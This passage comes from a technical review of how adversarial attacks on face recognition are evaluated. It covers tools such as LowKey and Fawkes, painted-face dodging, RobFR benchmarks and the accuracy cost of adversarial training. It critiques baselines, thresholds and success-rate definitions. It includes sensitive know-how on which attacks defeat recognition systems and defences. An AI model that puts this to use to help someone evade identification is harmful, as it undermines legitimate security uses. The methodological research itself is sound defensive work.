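The study reports accuracy after the attack, calculated over all probes, instead of a success rate. When the attackers had full access to the ResNet, its rank-1 accuracy fell from 84.4% to 0.0%, so the attack turned exactly 84.4% of probes from right to wrong. When they prepared the attack on one network with a different architecture, the ResNet's accuracy fell to 30.3%. By the bounds on an attack's effect, between 54% and 70% of probes went from right to wrong. The range is wide because the clean accuracy was low.

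Accuracy on a mixture of same-person and different-person pairs can understate the effect of an attack, as tests on Microsoft's face verification service show. The tests used 1,000 pairs, half of each kind. The attack reduced the share of same-person pairs that the service recognised from 83.0% to 2.1%. Overall accuracy fell only from 91.0% to 50.1%, because the service still rejected nearly all of the different-person pairs.

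### Altering the gallery instead of the probe

*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) alters the gallery photos and leaves the probes clean. People run the tool on their photos before posting them online, so that a company that collects the photos for its gallery cannot match them to new pictures of the same person. The baseline is therefore a search with the same probes and the original gallery photos.

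The tests used FaceScrub, a dataset with over 100,000 photos of 530 people, plus a million photos of other people as distractors. A tenth of each person's photos served as probes and the rest went into the gallery. The team altered the gallery photos of only 100 people. The tests used no threshold, and the accuracy figures cover all the probes tested, whether or not the system recognised them with the original gallery.

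| Gallery photos of the 100 people | Amazon, rank 1 | Amazon, top 50 | Microsoft, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Altered with Fawkes, an earlier tool | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Altered with *LowKey* | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The clean row matters most for Fawkes. Amazon's service left the right person out of the top 50 candidates in 5.1% of searches with Fawkes and 4.6% with the original photos, so Fawkes made almost no difference to an investigator willing to look through all 50. With LowKey, accuracy is so close to zero that the exact baseline hardly affects the conclusion.

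Cherepanova and colleagues also tested eight models of their own, with clean rank-1 accuracies between 95.6% and 96.2%. All eight put the right person in the top 50 for 96.7% or 96.8% of probes. Such similar results suggest that the models failed on mostly the same probes, perhaps because of wrong labels or unusable photos in the dataset more than weaknesses in the models.

A defence can also change the baseline. An operator might blur all photos slightly to remove the alterations. In the study, this blur lowered clean rank-1 accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model, to between 84.4% and 89.6%. It helped against a version of the attack not designed to survive blurring, but accuracy was still only 13–23%. The effect of that attack on the blurred system has to be measured from the lower baseline of 84–90%.

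Amazon's service had three different clean rank-1 accuracies in these two studies. It scored 82.0% in *ReFace*, with one photo of each of 500 enrolled people. The many gallery photos of each person probably helped it reach 93.7% in the main *LowKey* test, despite the distractors. In a smaller *LowKey* test with full-size photos and 200 probes of ten people, it scored 89.0%. An attack study therefore cannot take the clean accuracy of a commercial service from another paper.

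Neither study used probes of people who weren't enrolled, so neither measured FPIR. This omission matters for *LowKey* because an altered gallery photo gets an embedding far from those of its owner's other photos and might then match somebody else. Such false matches would raise FPIR.

### An attack study with non-mated searches

In *Cross-Resolution Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, Massoli, Falchi and Amato (2020) used the same kind of open-set test as NIST. They enrolled 8,581 people from VGGFace2 and stored one averaged embedding for each. The probes were ten photos each of 100 people, 50 of whom were enrolled, which gives 500 mated and 500 non-mated searches. They compared a standard network with one trained on photos of mixed resolution, and shrank the probes to several sizes.

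The study set the threshold where the system misses 1% of enrolled people and reported FPIR at that threshold. For rank-1 accuracy, it enrolled all 100 people who appear in the probes, for a gallery of 8,631. The clean results were as follows.

| Shorter side of probe | Standard network, rank-1 accuracy | Standard network, FPIR at 99% TPIR | Mixed-resolution network, rank-1 accuracy | Mixed-resolution network, FPIR at 99% TPIR |
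|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 79.5% | 75.0% | 96.7% | 38.6% |
| 24 pixels | 95.3% | 40.8% | 98.8% | 20.2% |
| 64 pixels | 99.8% | 0.8% | 99.4% | 3.6% |
| 256 pixels | 99.9% | 1.0% | 99.7% | 3.2% |

At 24 pixels, the standard network had a rank-1 accuracy of 95.3%, but to find 99% of enrolled people it would have to return a false match for about two strangers in five. The TPIR must also allow for long candidate lists, because with 16-pixel probes the network ranked the right person first only 79.5% of the time and could hardly reach a TPIR of 99% if it returned only one candidate.

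These clean figures probably overstate accuracy on new people. The probes came from the networks' own training data, and the team used only photos that had been classified correctly. This selection is reasonable for counting attack successes, but it almost guarantees high clean accuracy on the full-size images.

The standard network's rank-1 "hit rate" was 99.9% for clean photos and 12.2% after one attack on full-size probes, but these figures are not easy to compare. Massoli and colleagues describe a model with a lower hit rate under attack as more resilient, which makes sense only if a hit under attack means returning the person the attacker wanted to impersonate, not the person in the photo. The 12.2% would then be an impersonation rate, and the gap of almost 88 percentage points would not measure lost accuracy. The share of attacked probes for which the system still found the right person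 is missing.

The open-set results have the same problem. With full-size probes and the miss rate held at 1%, the standard network's FPIR was 1.0% on clean photos and 95% to 100% after attacks aimed at its classification output. The study treats the high values as a sign that the attacks worked badly. Fixing the miss rate also makes the threshold change from one attack to the next, whereas a real system would keep its threshold. The results therefore do not show how an attack affects TPIR or FPIR at the threshold an operator had chosen.

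Even the number of searches behind the attacked figures is unclear. Every clean FPIR in the table corresponds to a whole number of searches out of 500. Many of the attacked FPIRs do not (99.3% would be 496.5 searches), so they must have a different denominator.

### Models that do badly on clean photos

A model's clean accuracy can be much lower than its reputation suggests. In *FairDeFace*, Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues (2025) tested seven ways of disguising faces in photos, using common recognition models from an open-source library. They first ran the models on unaltered photos from four datasets. ArcFace did best but accepted only 84% of same-person pairs at an FMR of 10%. FaceNet accepted 78%, and two older models accepted less than 30%.

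An FMR of 10% is a hundred times higher than the one in *FACESEC*. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues chose it because the models accepted too few same-person pairs at strict thresholds. They had not expected such poor results and repeated the test on LFW, where the models did much better but still fell short of their published accuracy. They suggest that the library's versions of the models may differ from the originals in their trained weights and image preprocessing. The different-person pairs also came from within one demographic group, which makes false matches more likely.

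Low image quality probably contributed to ArcFace's errors on undisguised faces in BFW, a dataset balanced by race and sex. One face detector found a face in only 28% of BFW's photos, compared with almost all photos in the other datasets. Anyone who had assumed ArcFace's published accuracy would have wrongly blamed the disguises for many of these errors.

The study counts a disguise as successful if the system rejects a same-person pair. For Fawkes, this produced a strange result:

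| Dataset | Pairs missed without any disguise | Pairs missed with Fawkes |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 14.2% | 1.1% |
| DemogPairs | 19.5% | 3.9% |

Fawkes did not improve recognition. Like many dodging studies, the study compared each disguised photo with its own original in the verification tests, whereas the clean test must have used different photos of a person. The clean figures are therefore the wrong baseline. Comparing the disguised photos with other photos of the same people would probably have made many more pairs fail, with or without Fawkes.

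The Fawkes figures also exclude photos the tool could not process (16% of BFW and 51% of DemogPairs). The people in the remaining photos may be easier to recognise.

The identification test is a better comparison because it used different photos for training and testing. A classifier learned to recognise the people in each dataset and then had to name the person in a new photo, with no option of answering "nobody". It was wrong for 17% of unaltered photos and 37% with Fawkes, so almost half of Fawkes's apparent success may be ordinary error.

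### A competition that scored clean and attacked errors together

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev et al., 2025) reports on a competition at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). The private test set had 11,000 same-person pairs and 100,000 different-person pairs of good-quality photos, similar to those in visa applications. The test is far larger than the *FACESEC* test, but it is also a verification test without a gallery.

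The organisers measured clean performance by the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are the same. They ranked the entries by a robustness score,

$$(1-\text{EER})\times(1-\text{attack success rate}),$$

with the EER measured on attacked photos. The table gives the clean EER, the success rates of two dodging attacks and the overall score.

| Entry | Clean EER | Success of a noise attack (SI-FGSM) | Success of a grid of black lines | Overall robustness score |
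|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma | 4.11% | 14.00% | 71.09% | 0.512 |
| Gradient Ascent-0 | 12.90% | 20.81% | 73.15% | 0.424 |
| Gradient Ascent-1 | 13.11% | 21.90% | 72.95% | 0.419 |
| SaeidUCC | 39.24% | 41.30% | 53.83% | 0.239 |

The last entry, SaeidUCC, was wrong so often on clean photos that its attack results mean little. The noise attack succeeded in 41.3% of cases, but the system's error rate without an attack was already 39.2%. Accepting or rejecting pairs by coin toss would give an equal error rate of 50% and an attack success rate of 50%, for a score of 0.25, which is slightly higher than SaeidUCC's.

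Tremoço and colleagues do not state the threshold at which they measured success. If it was the threshold for the clean EER, subtracting the clean errors leaves about 10 percentage points of misses added by the noise attack for Team-Roma and 2 for SaeidUCC. Team-Roma, which won the competition, would then have lost the most to this attack. But SaeidUCC had far fewer correct matches to lose, so its smaller increase is weak evidence of robustness.

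Including the EER in the score mostly prevents a poor recogniser from winning, and the overall ranking follows the order of clean accuracy exactly. The exception was the black grid, where SaeidUCC, a poor recogniser, got the best score of the four. The organisers also published the clean EER beside each result, which is more useful than the combined score because it lets readers spot such cases.

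Even the best clean result would mean poor performance in a search. At a threshold with an FMR of 4.11%, a search against 100 enrolled people would return a false match for about 98% of strangers, assuming independent comparisons.

### Painted faces with an unpainted control

*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, March 2026) tested a physical attack with a much better baseline. The researchers painted stripes or chevrons on the faces of 20 volunteers. They took 1,120 photos, showing each volunteer without paint, with a random pattern and with two patterns optimised to confuse recognition models. Ten models then compared pairs of photos.

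| Paint | Mean accuracy of ten models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Random pattern | 94.9% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Optimised chevrons | 80.2% | 48.7% | 97.2% |
| Optimised stripes | 82.8% | 62.1% | 96.8% |

Clean accuracy was 99.5%, so ordinary errors can explain at most about half a percentage point of the failures. The random pattern, a second control, lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. Of the 19.3 points lost with the chevrons, roughly 15 therefore came from optimising the pattern and the rest from having paint on the face.

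The accuracy appears to cover only same-person pairs. In a computer simulation of the chevrons, one model's accuracy fell to 3.5%, which would be almost impossible if half the pairs had shown different people and the model had kept rejecting them. The 99.5% is therefore a true accept rate and should be reported with an FMR, but Borsukiewicz and colleagues give none. They tuned each model's threshold on the day using the unpainted photos, which makes the clean result somewhat optimistic. Twenty people also form only 190 different pairs, far too few to set the threshold a large gallery needs.

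A stricter threshold would probably have made the paint look more effective. The paint clearly lowered the similarity scores, but often not by enough to fall below the threshold. The photos were also easy to match because each person's were all taken on the same day in the same lighting. Several volunteers said they could not unlock their phones with the paint on. The team suggests that phones use stricter thresholds and that the attack might work better against searches of very large galleries, but it did not run any searches.

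For the simulation, the researchers used an image generator, GPT-5.2, to add the patterns to 92 LFW photos. As a control, they first had it redraw the faces without any pattern to check that people remained recognisable. Mean accuracy on these redrawn faces was again about 99.5%. With the chevrons, it fell to 26% in the simulation but only to 80% on real faces. Clean accuracy was practically the same in both tests, so it did not indicate that the simulation greatly overstated the attack's effect.

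### What the studies reported and left out

The table shows one main result from each study. Results marked as history are from before 2025.

| Study | Test and threshold | Clean result | Result under attack | What the attacked result counts | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massoli and colleagues (history) | Search of 8,581 people, threshold set for 99% TPIR | FPIR 1.0% | FPIR 95–100%, apparently with the attacker's target as the right answer | Unclear number of searches | TPIR and FPIR at a fixed threshold |
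| Tong and colleagues (history) | 100 same-person pairs, FMR 0.1% | None | 26–79% of pairs missed (VGGFace, attacker without knowledge of the model) | All pairs | Clean accuracy |
| Cherepanova and colleagues (history) | Search of 530 people plus distractors, no threshold | 93.7% rank-1 (Amazon) | 0.6% | All probes tested of the 100 protected people | FPIR |
| Hussain and colleagues (history) | Searches of 100 people, no threshold | 84.4% rank-1 (best model) | 30.3% (attack prepared on another network) | All probes | FPIR |
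| Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues | Same-person pairs, the library's thresholds | 80.5–85.8% accepted | 96.1–98.9% accepted (Fawkes) | Photos that Fawkes could process | Clean baseline for the same pairs |
| Tremoço and colleagues | 11,000 same-person and 100,000 different-person pairs | EER 4.11% (winner) | EER 25.93% | Attacked pairs | Threshold behind the success rate |
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues | Pairs of photos of 20 volunteers, threshold tuned on the day | 99.5% | 80.2% (chevrons) | All painted pairs | FMR |

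## Whether more accurate models resist attacks better

An accurate model is not necessarily hard to attack, though high clean accuracy makes an attack's effect easier to measure. Among models not trained to resist attacks, the more accurate ones are somewhat harder to fool, but an attacker with full access to the model can still fool them with an invisible change to the photo. The most resistant models have been trained to resist attacks, and this training makes them much less accurate on clean photos.

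### Fifteen ordinary models

*RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested 15 ordinary models, nine models with defences and two commercial services. The main test uses 6,000 pairs of LFW photos, and in half of the pairs both photos show the same person. A dodging attack alters one photo in a same-person pair until the model rejects the match. An impersonation attack alters one photo in a different-person pair until the model accepts the match. Each model uses the threshold at which it classifies the most LFW pairs correctly.

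The attacker may change each pixel value by up to $\epsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 255. For each pair, the team searched for the smallest $\epsilon$ at which the attack worked, then took the median over all pairs. A higher median means a more resistant model. The table shows results for MIM, an attack that uses the model's own gradients to alter the photo in small steps.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Median change needed for dodging | Median change needed for impersonation |
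|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 98.2% | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| FaceNet | 99.2% | 1.28 | 1.42 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 99.5% | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| ArcFace | 99.5% | 1.62 | 1.25 |
| Softmax-IR | 99.6% | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| CosFace-IR | 99.7% | 1.91 | 1.14 |

("IR" marks models that share one network, IResNet50.)

Yang and colleagues conclude that accurate models such as ArcFace are not substantially more robust. This is right in absolute terms, since even the most resistant of the 15 models fails on half of the pairs when an attack changes each pixel value by at most 2 out of 255.

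They also write that high accuracy has no positive effect on robustness, which fits their figures less well. Across the 15 models, the correlation between clean accuracy and the change needed for a successful attack is 0.75 for dodging and 0.31 for impersonation, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. With so few models, the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 0.4 to 0.9 for dodging and −0.2 to 0.7 for impersonation.

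These models are a poor sample for finding a correlation, because their clean accuracy ranges only from 98.2% to 99.7%. Thirteen of them lie between 99.2% and 99.7%, a difference of 30 pairs out of 6,000, so a few mislabelled pairs or chance errors can change their order. Accuracy could therefore still matter for resisting impersonation, despite the weak result. The result for dodging is stronger, but the most accurate models also tend to have larger networks, which could explain their resistance instead.

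The two commercial services, Microsoft and Tencent, fit the same loose pattern. The team altered photos using four public models, changing each pixel value by up to 8, and submitted them to both services. During preparation, the attack repeatedly hid small squares around the eyes, nose and other landmarks so that the result would not depend on the region one model relies on most. It succeeded against Microsoft in 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts. Tencent's service resisted better and was more accurate on clean photos (99.5% versus 98.8%), but two services are too few to establish a trend.

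### What the success rate counts

*RobFR* defines the attack success rate as

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{pairs judged wrongly after the attack}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Pairs that the model already got wrong therefore count as successes. For the ordinary models, this adds less than two percentage points, averaged over both kinds of pair. For the defended models with clean accuracies of 85% to 91%, it adds 9 to 15 points.

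The median change can have the same problem. If a model gets 15% of same-person pairs wrong without an attack, those pairs count as needing zero change. The median over all pairs is then the 41st percentile of the pairs the model got right. This makes the model look easier to attack on those pairs than it is.

### Architecture, loss and type of attack

Yang and colleagues also conclude that a model's architecture matters more than its loss function. Their dodging results support this. The median change needed to dodge recognition ranged from 1.25 to 1.91 across eight models trained with the CosFace loss on different networks, and from 1.47 to 1.91 across five models with the same network and differently named losses. For impersonation, however, the loss made the bigger difference, with medians of 0.80 to 1.14 across networks and 0.94 to 1.50 across losses.

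Even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the loss. Two of the five models, AM-IR and CosFace-IR, use the same network and the same loss formula under different names, but their dodging medians are 1.47 and 1.91, the lowest and highest of the five. Some other setting, such as margin size, must explain that gap. The thresholds may also contribute, because each model has its own best threshold and these may not give the same FMR.

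A model can also resist one kind of change and fail against another. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, tested nine systems against eight kinds of change, including faint noise, glasses, masks, lighting, ageing and pose. One system was among the most robust to changes of pose and the least robust to adversarial glasses. A correlation between accuracy and overall robustness would therefore depend on which changes a study included.

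Their test suite, RobFace, is a fixed collection of altered photos, so testing with it is about 200 times faster than attacking each system anew. The team chose the photos so that scores on them would match the results of full attacks, and the correlation between the two was 0.90 to 0.99 for each kind of change.

Developers can train on a fixed suite, which can inflate their systems' scores. When the team fine-tuned one system on the suite, its score against glasses rose from 0 to 0.98, but it scored only 0.52 on a newly drawn version. The fine-tuning had made the system more robust, but the original suite overstated the gain by almost a factor of two.

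### Noise, blur and changes of appearance

Bad weather or a cheap camera can also alter a photo, though not in a way chosen to do the most damage. Researchers call these accidental changes common corruptions. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 open models and three commercial services on 20 corruptions, such as fog, blur and noise, and ten changes of appearance, such as ageing, makeup and a turned head. It applied each change at five strengths, and its main test again used pairs of LFW photos.

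They say in one place that robustness to corruptions is uncorrelated with clean accuracy, and in another that it is weakly correlated. They also say that robustness to changes of appearance depends strongly on clean accuracy. Their own averages support only the claim about appearance. Across the 19 models, clean accuracy has a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on changed appearance and 0.77 with accuracy on corrupted photos. The 0.77 is partly due to two old models with low accuracy. Without them the correlation drops to about 0.6, which is still stronger than weak.

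The corruption results show that clean accuracy is a poor way to choose between good models. TopoFR, a recent model, had a clean accuracy of 99.78% but averaged 92.5% on corrupted photos. ArcFace had a clean accuracy of 99.50% and averaged 95.2% on corrupted photos. With Gaussian noise, which adds random variation to every pixel, ArcFace was 11 percentage points more accurate than TopoFR.

The commercial services differed even more, mainly because they often found no face in a corrupted photo. The last column of the table counts these failures as errors.

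| Service | Clean accuracy | Corrupted samples rejected | Accuracy on all corrupted samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 99.75% | 19.9% | 78.6% |
| Aliyun | 99.65% | 35.3% | 64.3% |
| iFLYTEK | 97.99% | 25.7% | 69.7% |

Aliyun was far more accurate than iFLYTEK on clean photos but less accurate on corrupted ones. When it accepted a corrupted photo, its accuracy was usually about 99%, so most of its errors were rejections. In a real system, rejecting a photo would stop an impersonator but help someone trying to avoid recognition.

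A model that handles corrupted photos well does not necessarily resist attacks well. The clearest evidence is Kang and colleagues' finding that models trained to withstand attacks did worse on corrupted photos than ordinary models. One such model averaged 80.6%, compared with 91.2% for an ordinary model with a similar loss. In fog, the ordinary model scored 90.4% and the attack-trained model scored 61.2%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

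### Adversarial training and its cost

The special training behind those results is called adversarial training. It attacks the network while the network is still learning:

1. Take a batch of training photos.
2. For each photo, search for the small change that most increases the network's error. Yang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 out of 255 per pixel value and used nine search steps.
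3. Adjust the network so that it classifies the altered photos correctly.
4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated network.

In symbols, the training looks for network weights $\omega$ that solve

$$\min_{\omega}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\lVert\eta_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}L(x_i+\eta_i,\,y_i;\,\omega),$$

where $x_i$ is a photo, $y_i$ the person's identity, $\eta_i$ the change and $L$ the loss. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the learning. The repeated attacks also make training much slower.

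*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) attributes the loss of clean accuracy to distortions in the embedding space. One way to picture this is that an ordinary network can tell two similar people apart by faint details of skin texture or the outline of an eye. An attacker can erase or imitate these details, so adversarial training teaches the network to rely on them less. The network then has less information for separating people, even in unaltered photos.

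Yang and colleagues measured both sides of this exchange. Their results for the defended models, again with the MIM attack, include the following.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Median change needed for dodging | Median change needed for impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Softmax-IR) | 99.6% | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| JPEG compression of the input | 99.6% | 2.58 | 2.16 |
| Random resizing and padding of the input | 99.4% | 4.25 | 4.59 |
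| Standard adversarial training (PGD-AT) | 91.3% | 10.83 | 10.62 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 10.97 | 10.64 |
| Adversarial training with ArcFace loss | 87.7% | 10.19 | 11.84 |
| Adversarial training with AM-Softmax loss | 85.0% | 10.20 | 11.02 |

(TRADES is a variant of adversarial training meant to balance clean accuracy against robustness.)

Adversarial training made dodging about six times harder by this measure, but it also multiplied the clean error rate by more than 20, from 0.4% to 8.7% with the standard method. It protected less well against attacks that limit the total change to the photo instead of the change to each pixel. With the strongest attack of that kind, standard adversarial training raised the median change needed for dodging only from 0.78 to 2.06.

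Processing the input barely lowers clean accuracy, but it may protect the model less than it appears to. With that same strong attack, JPEG compression gave a median of 0.75, slightly below the undefended model's. Random resizing did better, at 1.86, but an attacker who knew about it could look for a change that works across many random sizes. These defences should be tested with attacks adapted to them, as Carlini and colleagues advise.

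The correlation between clean accuracy and resistance to attack can depend on which models are included. Among the six adversarially trained models, those with higher clean accuracy were harder to dodge, with a correlation of 0.93, although clean errors probably lowered some of the medians. The more accurate models were also harder to dodge among the 15 ordinary ones. But if a study pooled both groups, the less accurate models would look far more resistant, because the type of training has a much larger effect than the differences within each group.

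Models protected against small image changes may also remain vulnerable to other attacks. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) used generated faces to test adversarially trained models from the RobFR library and a model with a mathematical guarantee against small changes, and found both kinds potentially vulnerable.

### Attempts to lower the cost

The most detailed recent figures on this drawback come from visual place recognition, in which a system searches a gallery of photos from known places to find where a new photo was taken. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) compared ordinary adversarial training with a new method, ARAFT, on two models, SuperVLAD and BoQ. Before either kind of training, both models had a rank-1 accuracy of zero under attack.

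| Method and limit on lost clean accuracy | SuperVLAD, rank-1 accuracy under attack | BoQ, rank-1 accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ARAFT, at most 5 points | 47.3% | 55.3% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, at most 5 points | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, at most 10 points | 21.7% | 28.7% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, no limit | 56.1% | 58.3% |

Ordinary adversarial training has zeros in the second row because every version of it lost more than five points of clean accuracy, which left only the original model. It did become more robust than ARAFT, but only in versions that lost 13 to 14 points. The loss therefore depends heavily on the method and is not fixed at the eight or more points seen in *RobFR*. We don't know whether ARAFT would work as well on faces, because places differ from each other in other ways than faces do, and the figures involve no threshold for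 rejecting unknown places.

A different approach leaves the recognition model unchanged and adds a separate module. Kilany and Mahfouz describe FaceGuard, which detects altered photos and removes the alteration before recognition. Because it cleans only the photos it flags, it can keep the original accuracy for legitimate users. But it has to detect an attack before it can remove it, so it may miss new kinds of attack.

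### Accuracy under attack or the drop from clean

A defended model can look better or worse than an ordinary one depending on which metric a study reports. In this invented example, both models have the same FPIR on clean photos and face the same two dodging attacks.

| | Ordinary model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean TPIR | 99% | 88% |
| TPIR under a weak attack | 82% | 80% |
| Drop | 17 points | 8 points |
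| TPIR under a strong attack | 5% | 65% |
| Drop | 94 points | 23 points |

Under the weak attack, the defended model's TPIR drops less than half as much as the ordinary model's, but the ordinary model still identifies more people. The model recommended in a paper would therefore depend on whether the paper reported only the drop or only TPIR under attack. Under the strong attack, the defended model does better on both measures.

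Kang and colleagues' results include a real example of this, although with random noise instead of an attack. Gaussian noise lowered an ordinary model's accuracy from 99.5% to 81.8% and a TRADES-trained model's from 90.7% to 79.1%. The TRADES model lost fewer points (11.6, compared with 17.8) but was still less accurate on the noisy photos.

For an operator, the choice also depends on how often attacks happen. If a share $a$ of mated probes is attacked, the overall TPIR is

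$$(1-a)\,p+a\,r,$$

where $p$ is the clean TPIR and $r$ the TPIR under attack. With the strong attack in the example, the defended model gains 60 points on attacked probes and loses 11 on all the others. It identifies more people overall only if $a$ exceeds $11/(11+60)$, or about 15%. Under the weak attack, it never does.

ARAFT lowered SuperVLAD's clean accuracy by 4.6 points and raised its accuracy under attack by 47.3, so the same calculation gives a break-even share of about 9%. This calculation assumes that every miss is equally serious, but a police force might accept many ordinary misses to catch the few wanted people who try to avoid recognition.

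### From pairs to open-set searches

*RobFR*, *OODFace* and RobFace all test pairs of photos, and none of these results gives TPIR and FPIR for gallery searches that include both enrolled and unenrolled people. The difference between testing pairs and searching a gallery is especially serious for adversarially trained models. At a clean accuracy of 91.3%, a model whose errors are evenly split between the two kinds of pair has an FMR of 8.7%. If comparisons are independent, a search of ten enrolled people would return a false match for about 60% of strangers, and a search of 100 would return one for almost all of them.

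A usable system would need a much stricter threshold, which would lower TPIR on clean photos too. Adversarial training therefore probably reduces clean accuracy in an open-set search by well over eight percentage points, and the loss would grow with the size of the gallery. The stricter threshold would also make dodging easier and impersonation harder than the median changes in *RobFR* suggest. To find out whether the defended models would keep their advantage, researchers would have to set each model's threshold to give the same low FPIR on one gallery, then attack probes of enrolled and unenrolled people without changing the thresholds.
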